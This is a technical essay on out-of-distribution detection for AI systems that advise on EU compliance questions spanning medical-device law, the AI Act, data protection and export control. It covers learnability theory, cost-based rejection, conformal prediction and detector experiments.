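# Out-of-distribution detection for AI compliance decisions that span several technical and legal domains

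## Compliance questions that cross domains, and what makes one unfamiliar

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that come from a different mix of cases than an AI model's training data. Engineers use it in self-driving cars and medical robots so that the machine can stop or call a person when it meets something unfamiliar. The same idea applies to AI systems that advise companies on whether a product or practice complies with the law. Such a system may apply each relevant body of rules well without having learned how they affect one another. Ideally, it would flag questions that depend on those interactions for human review or extra checks.

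A manufacturer sells a wearable heart monitor in the EU. The monitor records the wearer's heart rhythm, and an AI model diagnoses irregularities. The product contains encryption, and its software sends patient data to servers abroad. It falls under four *domains*, each a body of legal or technical rules with its own texts and specialists. Medical-device law governs the product's safety and performance. AI law, here the EU's AI Act, governs the diagnostic model. Data-protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), governs the patient data. Export control restricts sending certain goods, software and technology abroad, including some encryption. The manufacturer could get a sound answer from a specialist in each domain and still not know whether it may ship the product.

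That happens when the case contains a *cross-domain interaction*, meaning that the answer under several domains together does not follow from the answers under each domain alone.

### How bodies of rules interact

In the mildest form of cross-domain question, the duties under each law add up. The Medical Device Coordination Group, or MDCG (2025), made up of representatives of the EU member states, and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board jointly endorsed a set of questions and answers on how device law and the AI Act fit together. The European Commission's notice announcing it, *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), is dated 19 June 2025. The basic position is a "simultaneous and complementary application" of the two laws. Device law already requires the heart monitor's manufacturer to have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for controlling design and production. The AI Act requires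 such a system to cover at least thirteen aspects, but the manufacturer may add these to its existing system and keep a single set of technical documentation. An adviser who answered under each law separately and combined the answers would be roughly right here, but only because of how the two laws relate to each other, since neither displaces the other.

Often a status under one law determines what another law requires. Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system that is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, to examine it. Device classes run from I, the lowest risk, to III. Devices in Class IIa or above meet this condition, but plain Class I devices do not because they need no notified body. The same diagnostic model can therefore be high-risk or not under the AI Act depending on its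 class under device law. High-risk status under the AI Act does not, in turn, raise a device's class, as the MDCG points out.

Exceptions can also depend on a status, and sometimes three laws are involved. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, added a rule for high-risk AI systems that fall within the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the cybersecurity of digital products. Such a system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act. The rule doesn't apply to the heart monitor, because medical devices fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, as the MDCG mentions in a note under its answer on cybersecurity. Someone who knew only the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act might mistakenly tell the manufacturer that it does.

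One rule can also override another. The AI Act identifies high-risk systems partly through Annex I, which lists product laws, including medical device law, and partly through Annex III, which lists sensitive uses. For most Annex III uses, the provider checks compliance internally, without a notified body. If the same system is also a medical device that needs a notified body, the MDCG says Annex I alone should prevail, and the manufacturer follows the device-law procedure.

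And duties can conflict. Under the AI Act, a manufacturer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it and step in. For a highly autonomous surgical device, though, the MDCG warns that the software should not let a person intervene in critical parts of an operation where this would leave the patient at risk. The manufacturer has to work out the balance in its risk assessment. (The heart monitor raises a smaller version of the problem: should the wearer be able to silence an alarm?)

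Real questions tend to mix these forms. Suppose the manufacturer wants a laboratory abroad to reuse patients' heart recordings to test the diagnostic model for bias. A data-protection specialist might say the plan is fine if the manufacturer has the special legal ground required for health data and safeguards for the transfer abroad. An AI-law specialist might add that the AI Act obliges the manufacturer to look for bias anyway.

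The special legal ground may well sit in the AI Act, however. Article 4a, which the European Union inserted through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), exceptionally allows providers to process such data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A recital in that regulation ties this permission to the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest. One condition is that the data "are not transmitted, transferred or otherwise accessed by other parties", so a manufacturer relying on Article 4a cannot assume that the usual transfer safeguards are enough. The article leaves open whether a laboratory working strictly on the manufacturer's instructions is one of the "other parties". Another condition is state-of-the-art security. In practice that is likely to involve strong encryption, and sending encryption software to the laboratory might raise a separate export-control question.

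Official guidance helps with some of this, but it is not law. The MDCG states that only the Court of Justice of the EU can give binding interpretations. Its document also deals mainly with one pair of domains, while four domains allow eleven combinations of two or more.

### Four reasons for not having an answer

An AI adviser may be unable to properly answer a question about the heart monitor for at least four reasons, which require different responses.

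The domain may be new to the system. If, for example, its training data covered devices, AI and data protection but not export control, the encryption question should go to an export-control specialist, and the developers know to add material on export control.

A question may also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar domains in a new way. The system may have processed many questions about the Cyber Resilience Act and many about medical devices, but none in which a product's status as a medical device made the shortcut unavailable. Such a question is an *uncovered interaction*, meaning a cross-domain interaction with no instance in the training data or in the document collection the system searches. Forwarding it to a single specialist may not help much, because each specialist could find their own part unremarkable. It needs someone who knows both fields, or two specialists who discuss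 it together.

The law itself may be unsettled, as with the relation between device law and the AI Act. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed making device law the primary framework for AI in medical devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Parliament voted for a restructuring with a similar effect in March 2026, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*. Negotiators did not keep that change, and medical technologies remained under parallel requirements after the provisional deal of 6 May, according to MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter*, which is written for the device industry.

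Both laws still apply under the final regulation, but where device law protects people at least as well, the Commission may limit particular AI Act duties. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. The argument continued in September 2026, when the TÜV-Verband warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against taking medical devices out of the AI Act during the reform of device law. The association represents German testing organisations and has an interest in the outcome. Nobody can yet tell the heart monitor's manufacturer which AI Act duties it will escape. The useful response is to say so, give the Commission's deadline, and plan for more than one result.

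Finally, a needed fact may be missing. If the manufacturer has not said which class its device falls into, legal knowledge alone cannot determine whether the AI model is high-risk under Article 6(1), so the system should ask for the class.

Only an unknown domain and an unknown combination of domains are gaps in the training data. A system could have every legal text and decided case and still lack the device's class, or a rule that the Commission has yet to write. OOD detection is therefore the wrong tool for missing facts and unsettled law. For example, a question about the overlap between device law and the AI Act may look ordinary to a detector because lawyers have written so much about it.

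### What counts as unfamiliar

A model's *training distribution* is the mix of cases from which its training data came. For example, a model might be trained on 10,000 past compliance questions, with 6,000 about data protection, 3,000 about devices and 1,000 about the AI Act, and hardly any that touch two of these at once. A new question is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different mix. A question about fishing quotas would be *far* OOD, since it looks nothing like the training data. The question about the Cyber Resilience Act shortcut would be *near* OOD, since every term in it may appear often in the training data and only the combination is absent. Uncovered interactions like this one are hard to detect because most of what a detector could measure looks normal, and there are proofs that under some conditions no detector can succeed.

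A distinction in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) suggests why restricting the system to the topics it is meant to cover would not be enough. The paper separates the range of situations that a system's designers intend it to handle from the part of that range that the model has learned. Its example is a traffic-sign reader in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the intended range, but a rare sign that appears in only a few training images is inside it, and the model may never have learned that sign. The heart-monitor question resembles the rare sign. A company that buys an adviser on EU product law expects it to handle such questions, so a rule such as "answer only questions about EU products" would not exclude this one.

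Questions can also be unfamiliar in different ways. Hodge and colleagues define a *covariate shift* as a change in the distribution of inputs, p(*x*), while the relation between inputs and answers, p(*y*|*x*), stays the same. Here *x* is the question and *y* is the right answer. One example is a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. Another is a compliance system trained on lawyers' memos that now receives terse notes from engineers, with unfamiliar wording but the same right answers.

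A *semantic shift* affects the answers. A new category may appear, as when a model trained only on the labels "permitted" and "forbidden" is given a case whose correct label is "permitted until August 2028". The meaning of an existing category may also change. Hodge and colleagues call this a concept shift, in which p(*y*|*x*) changes while p(*x*) stays the same.

Changes in the law produce concept shifts all the time. From what date must the heart monitor's manufacturer meet the AI Act's high-risk rules? Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* gives 2 August 2028 and describes this as twelve months' extra time. The question is word for word the same as it was before the amendment, so a detector that looks only at questions has nothing to notice. (MedTech Europe's newsletter puts the old deadline at 2 August 2026, a year earlier than Mondaq's account implies, which gives some idea of the material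 a model may have to learn from.)

Hodge and colleagues list interactions that designers did not account for among the causes of semantic shift, but legal questions seem harder to classify. If *x* contains all the facts, the law connecting *x* to *y* has not changed and the question only comes from a region with little training data, which is a covariate shift. If the right answer is "allowed under each law taken separately, but not in this combination", however, and the system has only ever produced "allowed" and "not allowed", it also lacks a category for the answer, which makes the shift semantic too. One question can fit both descriptions, and a detector built for one kind of shift may miss the other.

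### Scores, thresholds and measures

A *detector* is a procedure that scores each query and flags it when the score passes a *threshold*. The score may come from the model that answers the query or from a separate program that wraps the model.

Researchers measure detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that a detector scores a random case of the target kind above a random ordinary one. Suppose three uncovered interactions receive scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, where a higher score means less familiar, and four ordinary questions receive 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each uncovered interaction with each ordinary question gives twelve pairs, and the uncovered interaction has the higher score in nine of them (four for the 0.9, three for the 0.7 and two for the 0.4). The AUROC is therefore 9/12, or 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

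AUROC can be computed without choosing a threshold, but using the detector requires one. The *false-positive rate at 95% detection* is therefore closer to what users of the detector care about. It is the share of ordinary cases flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the target cases. With only three uncovered interactions, the detector must catch all three to reach 95%, so the threshold must be just below 0.4. Two of the four ordinary questions score higher than that, so the false-positive rate is 50%, even though the detector's AUROC of 0.75 may seem respectable.

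The practical effect of a false-positive rate depends on how rare the target cases are. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions are uncovered interactions. A detector that catches 19 of them with a false-positive rate of 40% also flags 392 of the 980 ordinary questions, so fewer than one in twenty flagged questions is an uncovered interaction. If the false-positive rate were 5%, there would be 49 false alarms, and more than a quarter of the flagged questions would be uncovered interactions.

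Hodge and colleagues advise developers to write requirements in this form, as a false-positive rate at a stated detection rate, because "a robust OOD detector" gives them no target to meet. Some papers use nearly the same name for a metric that reverses the roles, which can mislead readers. They set the threshold so that the system accepts 95% of ordinary cases, then report the share of unfamiliar cases it also accepts.

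A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the answers to which it assigns 90% confidence should be correct. But calibration is an average over some mix of questions. Suppose a system assigns 90% to each of 1,000 answers. It gets 874 of the 950 single-domain questions right (92%), but only 26 of the 50 cross-domain questions (52%). Altogether 900 of the 1,000 answers are right, so the system is perfectly calibrated on this test even though nearly half of its cross-domain answers are wrong. Calibration on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence about rare ones, unless someone tests the rare ones separately.

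### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

An OOD flag means that a question appears to come from outside the distribution the model was trained on, but the answer may still be correct. A model that has never seen a question combining device law and the AI Act on quality management might still answer it correctly by listing the duties under each, because in this case the combined duties are the sum of the two lists. Researchers want models to generalise in this way, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) includes accurate performance under distribution shift in its definition of reliability. A detector that flags every unfamiliar question will therefore send some correct answers to people for review.

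The opposite error worries me-too products and careful ones alike, because here no flag appears at all.

A model can get a familiar question wrong. In the traffic-sign example, Hodge and colleagues describe a model whose developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score. As a result, the model failed to learn one particular sign, even though that sign was well within the range of familiar inputs.

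Compliance has gaps like this. The AI Act places duties on the "deployer" of a system, while device law speaks of the "user" of a device. The MDCG warns that the two terms do not correspond. A user can be any lay person who uses the device, but someone who uses an AI system for a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer. A patient wearing the heart monitor at home is therefore a user but not a deployer. Both words are common in the training data of any compliance model, so an OOD detector has no reason to flag the question, and a model that treats them as synonyms will assign the patient legal duties the patient does not have. A detector could find nearly all uncovered interactions and still let most wrong answers through, if most of them concern familiar questions.

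## What can be proved about detecting unfamiliar cases

### Two domains and no joint case

The smallest example of an uncovered interaction has two domains, A and B. Let *a* be 1 if domain A applies to a question and 0 if it does not, and define *b* the same way for domain B. The answer *y* is a number, say how many documents a manufacturer must submit. The correct number is

*y* = α*a* + β*b* + γ*ab*

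Here α is what A requires alone, β is what B requires alone, and γ is the difference that combining them makes. The product *ab* is 1 only when both domains apply, so γ has no effect on single-domain questions.

Half the training cases involve only A, and the other half involve only B. If the A cases always need five documents and the B cases always need three, then α = 5 and β = 3. But *ab* is 0 in every training case, so γ could be anything. If the duties add up, γ is 0 and the manufacturer must submit eight documents. If the A documents also satisfy B, γ is −3 and the manufacturer must submit five. If the combination triggers an extra assessment that needs two more documents, γ is 2 and the total is ten. All three values of γ fit the training data perfectly, and more cases of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

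If the developers may assume that γ = 0, the joint answer is α + β, which is roughly right for quality management under device law and the AI Act. One correctly answered joint case would also determine γ, provided γ is the same in all joint cases. Four domains allow eleven combinations of two or more, and each has its own interaction term that needs a separate assumption or separate evidence.

A detector may fail to flag a question that involves two domains together, even if it never saw such a question in training. Suppose half the training questions involve only domain A, the other half involve only domain B, and the detector estimates how common a question is by multiplying the separate frequencies of its parts. A and B each apply in half the training cases, so a joint question gets 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. A question about A alone also gets 1/4, because A applies in half the cases and B is absent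 from half. No threshold on this estimate can separate the joint questions from the A-only questions.

Multiplying would be correct if the domains occurred independently. But then a quarter of the training cases would be joint cases, and there would be nothing to detect. Counting combinations is better because it gives the joint question its true frequency of 0. This assumes that the system can correctly read *a* and *b* off the question. For example, it must infer that export control applies when the heart monitor's manufacturer mentions only "our partner laboratory". Counting also becomes harder as the number of relevant facts grows. Twenty yes-or-no facts have 1,048,576 combinations, so 10,000 training questions cover less than 1% of them, and many ordinary questions could get a frequency of 0.

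The counting detector did not require the value of γ. Recognising that a case is new can be easier than answering it, which raises the question of when a detector is guaranteed to work.

### When a detector can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, study a learner that sees only ordinary cases during training. In use, a share π of the cases comes from some unfamiliar distribution, and the learner knows neither π nor that distribution. It has to pick a function from a given class, such as all neural networks of a certain size. The function should classify ordinary cases correctly and mark the others as unfamiliar. Its risk is its average loss over the mix:

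*R* = (1 − π)*R*_in + π*R*_out

*R*_in is the average loss on ordinary cases, and *R*_out is the average loss on unfamiliar ones. A scenario is a pair of distributions, one ordinary and one unfamiliar. Detection is learnable for a set of scenarios if some algorithm's risk approaches the lowest risk available in the class as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every scenario in the set.

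Fang and colleagues show that this requires the following condition for every π:

lowest *R* = (1 − π) × lowest *R*_in + π × lowest *R*_out

In other words, some single function must match, or come arbitrarily close to, the best performance possible on each job separately. The training data contain no information about π, so the learner cannot determine how much performance on ordinary cases to give up to catch more unfamiliar ones.

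If any scenario is possible, the condition fails for every class in which one function accepts some input *x* as ordinary and another marks it as unfamiliar. In a scenario where every case, ordinary or unfamiliar, looks exactly like *x*, the first function makes no errors on the ordinary cases and the second makes none on the unfamiliar ones, so the right-hand side of the equation is 0. But any single function must give *x* one label, so if π is 1/2 and each error has a loss of 1, its risk is at least 1/2.

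Something similar can happen in compliance when two manufacturers submit identically worded questions but only one has a laboratory abroad. It can also happen when the question mentions the laboratory but the detector works from a compressed summary that leaves it out.

Fang and colleagues prove that, even if no input can be both ordinary and unfamiliar, detection is not learnable when the class of detectors has limited flexibility (a finite "VC dimension", which is typical of neural networks of a fixed size), can accept infinitely many inputs as ordinary, and can flag any given input. They prove similar results for AUROC, so choosing a better threshold alone would not solve the problem.

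They also find conditions under which learning is possible. For detectors based on standard fully connected networks, non-overlapping scenarios are learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite, given a suitable network and loss. The two-domain example has only four possible inputs, so a detector can memorize the ones it has seen. After ten training cases, the chance that one of the two ordinary combinations is still missing is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. The number of possible questions of at most 500 words is also finite, but far too large for any training set to contain them all.

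Another positive result applies when there are only finitely many possible ordinary distributions and the inputs lie in a bounded region. In this case, learning is possible if and only if, for each ordinary distribution, a single function can come arbitrarily close to the best performance on both that distribution and every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should design different detectors for different scenarios rather than expect one to work everywhere. They say it is an open question whether near-OOD detection is feasible, and this includes detecting uncovered interactions, which are near-OOD cases.

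### A more hopeful reply

Detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, argue that the results are pessimistic partly because of how they define learning. Under *uniform* learnability, developers can state in advance how many training cases will be enough for a given accuracy, whichever scenario turns out to be true. A company could know, for example, that 10,000 questions will be enough. Under *non-uniform* learnability, the algorithm will eventually stop and reach that accuracy, but the number of cases it needs depends on the scenario and has no limit known in advance.

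With the weaker definition, several negative results become positive:

| Assumption about the cases | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and unfamiliar cases do not overlap | No | No |
| There is a gap of known width between them | Yes | Yes, if the ordinary cases lie in a region of known, limited size |
| No overlap, and the density of either kind changes smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
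| No overlap, and the ordinary cases fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| As in the previous row, and the ordinary cases have a probability density | Yes | No, even in a region of limited size |

The first row rules out more than the earlier result, because it holds under the weaker definition and for any class of functions. Suppose that ordinary cases are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. In an alternative scenario, the line has a tiny gap, and all the unfamiliar cases sit at one point inside it. If the gap is small enough, a training sample will almost certainly look the same in both scenarios. A detector that accepts the whole line misses the unfamiliar cases, while one that guards against every possible gap must flag much of the line.

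Garov and Chaudhuri show that every learning algorithm has an expected risk of at least π(1 − π) in some scenario. If 20 in 1,000 questions are uncovered interactions, π is 0.02 and this minimum is 0.0196. A detector that never flags anything has a risk of 0.02, so no learning algorithm can guarantee a much lower risk across all scenarios. Their construction also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable.

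Detection is much easier when a gap of known width separates ordinary cases from unfamiliar ones. No unfamiliar case can lie within that distance of a training case, so the detector can safely accept everything within it and flag the rest. As training cases accumulate, the accepted area grows to cover nearly all ordinary cases. But the number of training cases needed may be enormous. The proof divides the region into small cells, and its upper bound on their number is (2√*d* × *R*/τ)^*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions, *R* is the size of the region and τ is the width of the gap. For ten dimensions and a region ten times as wide as the gap, this is about 10¹⁸ cells. Fewer training cases might be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

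Smooth density is the more interesting assumption for uncovered interactions because it allows unfamiliar cases to lie right next to ordinary ones. If ordinary cases thin out gradually towards the unfamiliar region, a detector can flag the areas where they are sparse. This assumption may not hold in compliance, because manufacturers have an incentive to design products that fall just short of a legal threshold, so ordinary cases may pile up right at the boundary.

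### Chow's rule

A system can get unfamiliar questions right and familiar ones wrong, so another approach uses the costs of errors and reviews to decide which answers need review. Let *p* be the probability that the system's answer is wrong. Suppose a wrong answer costs 50, a review costs 1, and the reviewer is always right. Answering without review then costs 50*p* on average, so the system should do so only if 50*p* < 1, or *p* < 2%.

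In general, the system should answer only if the probability of error is below the cost of review divided by the cost of an error. This is Chow's rule, which C. Chow published in 1970. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets the cost of an error to 1 and lets the review cost *c*(*x*) vary from question to question, so the system declines if its most probable answer has a probability of 1 − *c*(*x*) or less. In the example, *c* is 0.02, so the system answers only if that probability is above 98%.

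The system only needs to know which side of the threshold the probability of its answer is on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. If *c* is 0.2, it makes no difference whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) is therefore a little too strict in objecting that the rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, and that this is impossible in practice.

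Even this is demanding with a 2% threshold, though. To rule out an error rate of 2% or more with 95% confidence, a model would have to answer 149 randomly chosen test questions of the relevant kind without error. For an uncovered interaction, the developer may have no test questions. In the two-domain example, a model whose estimate of γ is 0 could be 99% confident that the manufacturer must submit eight documents. Chow's rule, applied to that confidence, would accept the answer whatever the true value of γ.

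*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) extends the rule to a mix of ordinary and unfamiliar cases. The best decision then also depends on a density ratio, which is how common the question is among ordinary cases divided by how common it is among unfamiliar ones. For the joint question this ratio is 0, so the system should decline however confident it is. But the detector that multiplies frequencies would put 1/4 in the numerator instead of the true value, 0, and the denominator cannot be estimated from the training data.

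### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee holds even if the model's own probabilities are wrong.

In the common "split" version, the developer trains the model and sets aside other questions with known answers, for example 99 of them, as a calibration set. The developer scores each of these questions by how badly its correct answer fits the model's prediction, for example as one minus the probability the model gave that answer. The 90th smallest score is the cut-off. For a new question, the prediction set includes every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off. The system can answer "permitted" if that is the only answer in the set, and can flag the question if the set also contains "forbidden".

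This works because, if the new question comes from the same mix as the calibration questions, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The argument requires the cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally probable. It does not require a good model, although a bad one will produce large and unhelpful sets.

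The 90% coverage (how often the prediction set contains the correct answer) is an average over both questions and the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. A company has only one calibration set, and coverage with that set may be lower. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives bounds on coverage with a single calibration set, including when the mix of questions has changed.

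Joint questions are not exchangeable with a calibration set of single-domain questions. Their correct answers might always score above the cut-off while a wrong answer scores below it, and the system would then confidently give a wrong answer every time. If 2% of new questions are like this and coverage on the rest stays at 90%, overall coverage falls only to 88.2%, which a compliance team could easily overlook. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes how coverage can also fall when the calibration set includes every domain but a harder one becomes more common in use.

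The standard correction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives more weight to calibration cases of the kinds that have become more common. If data-protection questions rise from 20% to 40% of the total, each one in the calibration set counts double, and each of the others counts 0.75. As *KMM-CP* (2026) sets out, this has three requirements:

- The relation between questions and correct answers must stay the same, which rules out changes in the law.
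- Every kind of question that arises in use must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration set.
- The weights must be known exactly. If the developer estimates them, the guarantee no longer holds and coverage depends on how good the estimates are.

An uncovered interaction fails the second requirement if the calibration data come from the same mix as the training data. Questions involving the interaction had a share of 0 in that mix and now have a positive share, so calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero. Reweighting single-domain questions cannot make up for the missing joint ones.

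Other corrections need less precise knowledge of the shift. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a 2023 result that limits the loss of coverage according to the distance between the old and new distributions. But if joint questions have no overlap with the calibration questions, that distance is as large as it can be, and the bound allows coverage on them to fall to zero. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) presents a method that learns weights from a few new questions whose answers are unknown. A company could try this with joint questions, but it would first have to recognise the joint questions, which is the original problem.

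### Real compliance questions

The two-domain derivation covers only learning from examples, but a language model can also learn from the text of the law. If its training data include the guidance that Annex I of the AI Act prevails over Annex III for certain devices, it might work out the joint answer without having seen a joint case. The derivation proves that single-domain examples do not determine γ, but a model could still get γ right, and only experiments can measure how often it gets γ wrong.

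It is also unclear which theorem applies. All the theorems refer to a distribution of ordinary cases, but a company that builds an adviser on someone else's language model usually cannot check which combinations of laws the model's training data contained. Whether there is a gap between ordinary and unfamiliar questions depends on how the system represents them. Changing "Class I" to "Class IIa" barely alters the text of a question, but it can make the heart monitor's diagnostic model high-risk under the AI Act. The more favourable theorems would apply if the system represented the two versions of the question far apart, and researchers can measure whether a given model does this.

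The negative results also concern the worst scenario in a set, as if an opponent had chosen it to defeat the detector. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that average performance could be much better, and most people who ask compliance questions are not trying to fool anyone. (A client who badly wants to hear "permitted" may be an exception.)

Both papers assume that the learner has no examples of unfamiliar cases. Fang and colleagues note that methods trained with such examples perform much better, but consider it a strong assumption that they are available. That assumption may be more realistic in compliance, because the domains are known in advance and lawyers can write questions that combine them. Four domains have only six pairs, so a company could commission a few dozen questions for each pair. The detector would then have examples of the interactions the lawyers thought of, but the theorems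 would still offer no assurance about the others.

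## Experiments with scores taken from a trained model

The theorems concern the worst case, so researchers use experiments to measure how well detectors do on average. Most of these experiments use photographs. Researchers usually take a model already trained for another task and compute a score from its output or internal values, which avoids retraining it.

### Confidence, distance and likelihood

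Suppose a classifier labels compliance questions "permitted" or "forbidden". It first converts the question into a list of numbers, called *features*. From the features it computes one number for each label, called a *logit*. It then converts the logits *z*₁ and *z*₂ into probabilities:

*p*₁ = exp(*z*₁) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂))

The simplest score is the higher of the two probabilities, and a low value counts as unfamiliar. The *energy* score also takes account of how large the logits are:

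*E* = −log(exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂))

An input with high energy counts as unfamiliar. If one question has logits of 4 and 0 and another has logits of 1 and −3, the higher probability is 98.2% for both, because it depends only on the gap between the logits. The energies are −4.02 and −1.02, so the second question is less familiar by energy. Both scores can be computed from the trained classifier alone.

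*Mahalanobis distance* uses the features instead. It compares the question's features *f* with the average features μ of the training questions under each label, and takes the smallest result:

*d*² = (*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ)

Here Σ describes how the features vary in the training data. If they vary independently, the formula divides each feature's deviation from the average by that feature's standard deviation, squares the result and adds up the squares. Suppose two features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A question 2 units from the average on only the first feature has a *d*² of 1, while one 2 units away on only the second has 16. The developer needs labelled training questions to calculate μ and Σ.

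*Nearest-neighbour distance* is the distance to the *k*-th closest training question. If *k* is 3 and the three closest questions are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 away, the score is 0.9. The score requires no labels, but the developer has to store the features of the training questions.

A *generative model* can estimate the probability of the question itself. A language model does this by estimating the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in turn and multiplying these probabilities. The developer trains the model on ordinary questions and treats a question with a low probability as unfamiliar. But rare words lower the probability of even an ordinary question. A *likelihood ratio* reduces this problem by dividing the question's probability by its probability under a second model, such as one trained on general text. If a product's name has a probability of 0.0001 under both models, it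 has no effect on the ratio.

The developer has to choose a threshold for each of these scores. If the developer sets aside 999 ordinary questions and puts the threshold at the 50th highest score, the chance of a false alarm is 5%, by the same reasoning as in conformal prediction. But this does not show what share of uncovered interactions the detector will catch. To set a threshold that catches 95% of them, the developer would need a sample of such interactions.

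Some researchers use unfamiliar examples to tune their detectors, and OpenOOD, a standard set of image benchmarks, reserves some for this purpose. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) argues that the resulting improvement can come from recognising a particular dataset rather than novelty. Its test is to leave that whole dataset out of the tuning.

### Do the scores answer the right question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues, roughly, that these scores do not measure whether an input comes from another distribution. Class probabilities and energy measure whether the model is uncertain which known label to choose, and Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances measure whether the features are far from those of the training data. An unusual cat could therefore be flagged as a new species, while a new species that looks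 like a cat could be missed.

Li and colleagues trained a small image network that distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance. The detector needed features that distinguish cats from dogs, but the network didn't have to learn those to tell cats from airplanes and trucks. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it labelled real trucks.

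To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues took four models trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They then trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, to separate the features of ordinary images from those of unfamiliar ones. The oracle was trained on unfamiliar images, which a normal detector never is, but it still could not clearly separate the two kinds on the harder datasets. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary through the features and a more flexible one might do better.

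They also found that detectors fail to use much of the information in the features. They computed the main directions in which the features of ordinary and unfamiliar images vary, then kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 of them, whichever number performed best. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average.

Irrelevant features can make Mahalanobis distance much less effective, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a model has 256 independent features, and unfamiliar cases differ from ordinary ones by three standard deviations on just one of them. Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of about 0.97 using that feature alone, but only about 0.61 using all 256, because random variation in the other 255 hides the difference.

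Developers cannot simply copy the improvement, because Li and colleagues needed the unfamiliar images to choose the directions. The choice also did not transfer between datasets. With one of the models, the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD, a dataset of objects outside the 1,000 categories, made the detector worse at recognising pictures of textures and wild plants and animals.

Scores based on uncertainty have their own problem, which is that they can confuse ambiguous inputs with unfamiliar ones. Some ImageNet photographs show several objects and could reasonably have several labels. The models were rightly uncertain about these photographs, which are ordinary training material. The scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. In compliance, the equivalent would be a familiar question on which lawyers disagree.

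Li and colleagues use the reversed false-positive rate, the share of unfamiliar cases that a detector accepts. Over 14 image models and three unfamiliar datasets, scores based on probabilities or logits accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar images on average. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted about 95% of the examples from SNLI, a dataset of sentences about image captions. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have answered many of those examples correctly anyway. For another dataset, the paper gives a rate of over 92% in its text but 83% to 88% in its table.

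Several fixes helped less than hoped. *Outlier exposure* trains a model to be uncertain about a chosen set of unfamiliar images. It improved detection of most new categories, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced images of familiar categories. Ensembles and Bayesian methods estimate uncertainty about the model itself. That uncertainty shrinks as ordinary training data accumulate, even if the unfamiliar cases remain just as unfamiliar. Larger models did better, but the oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5% for the largest one tested.

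Li and colleagues also tried adding an "anything else" category. They trained a model on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The model recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. A detector trained on joint questions from lawyers could fail in the same way.

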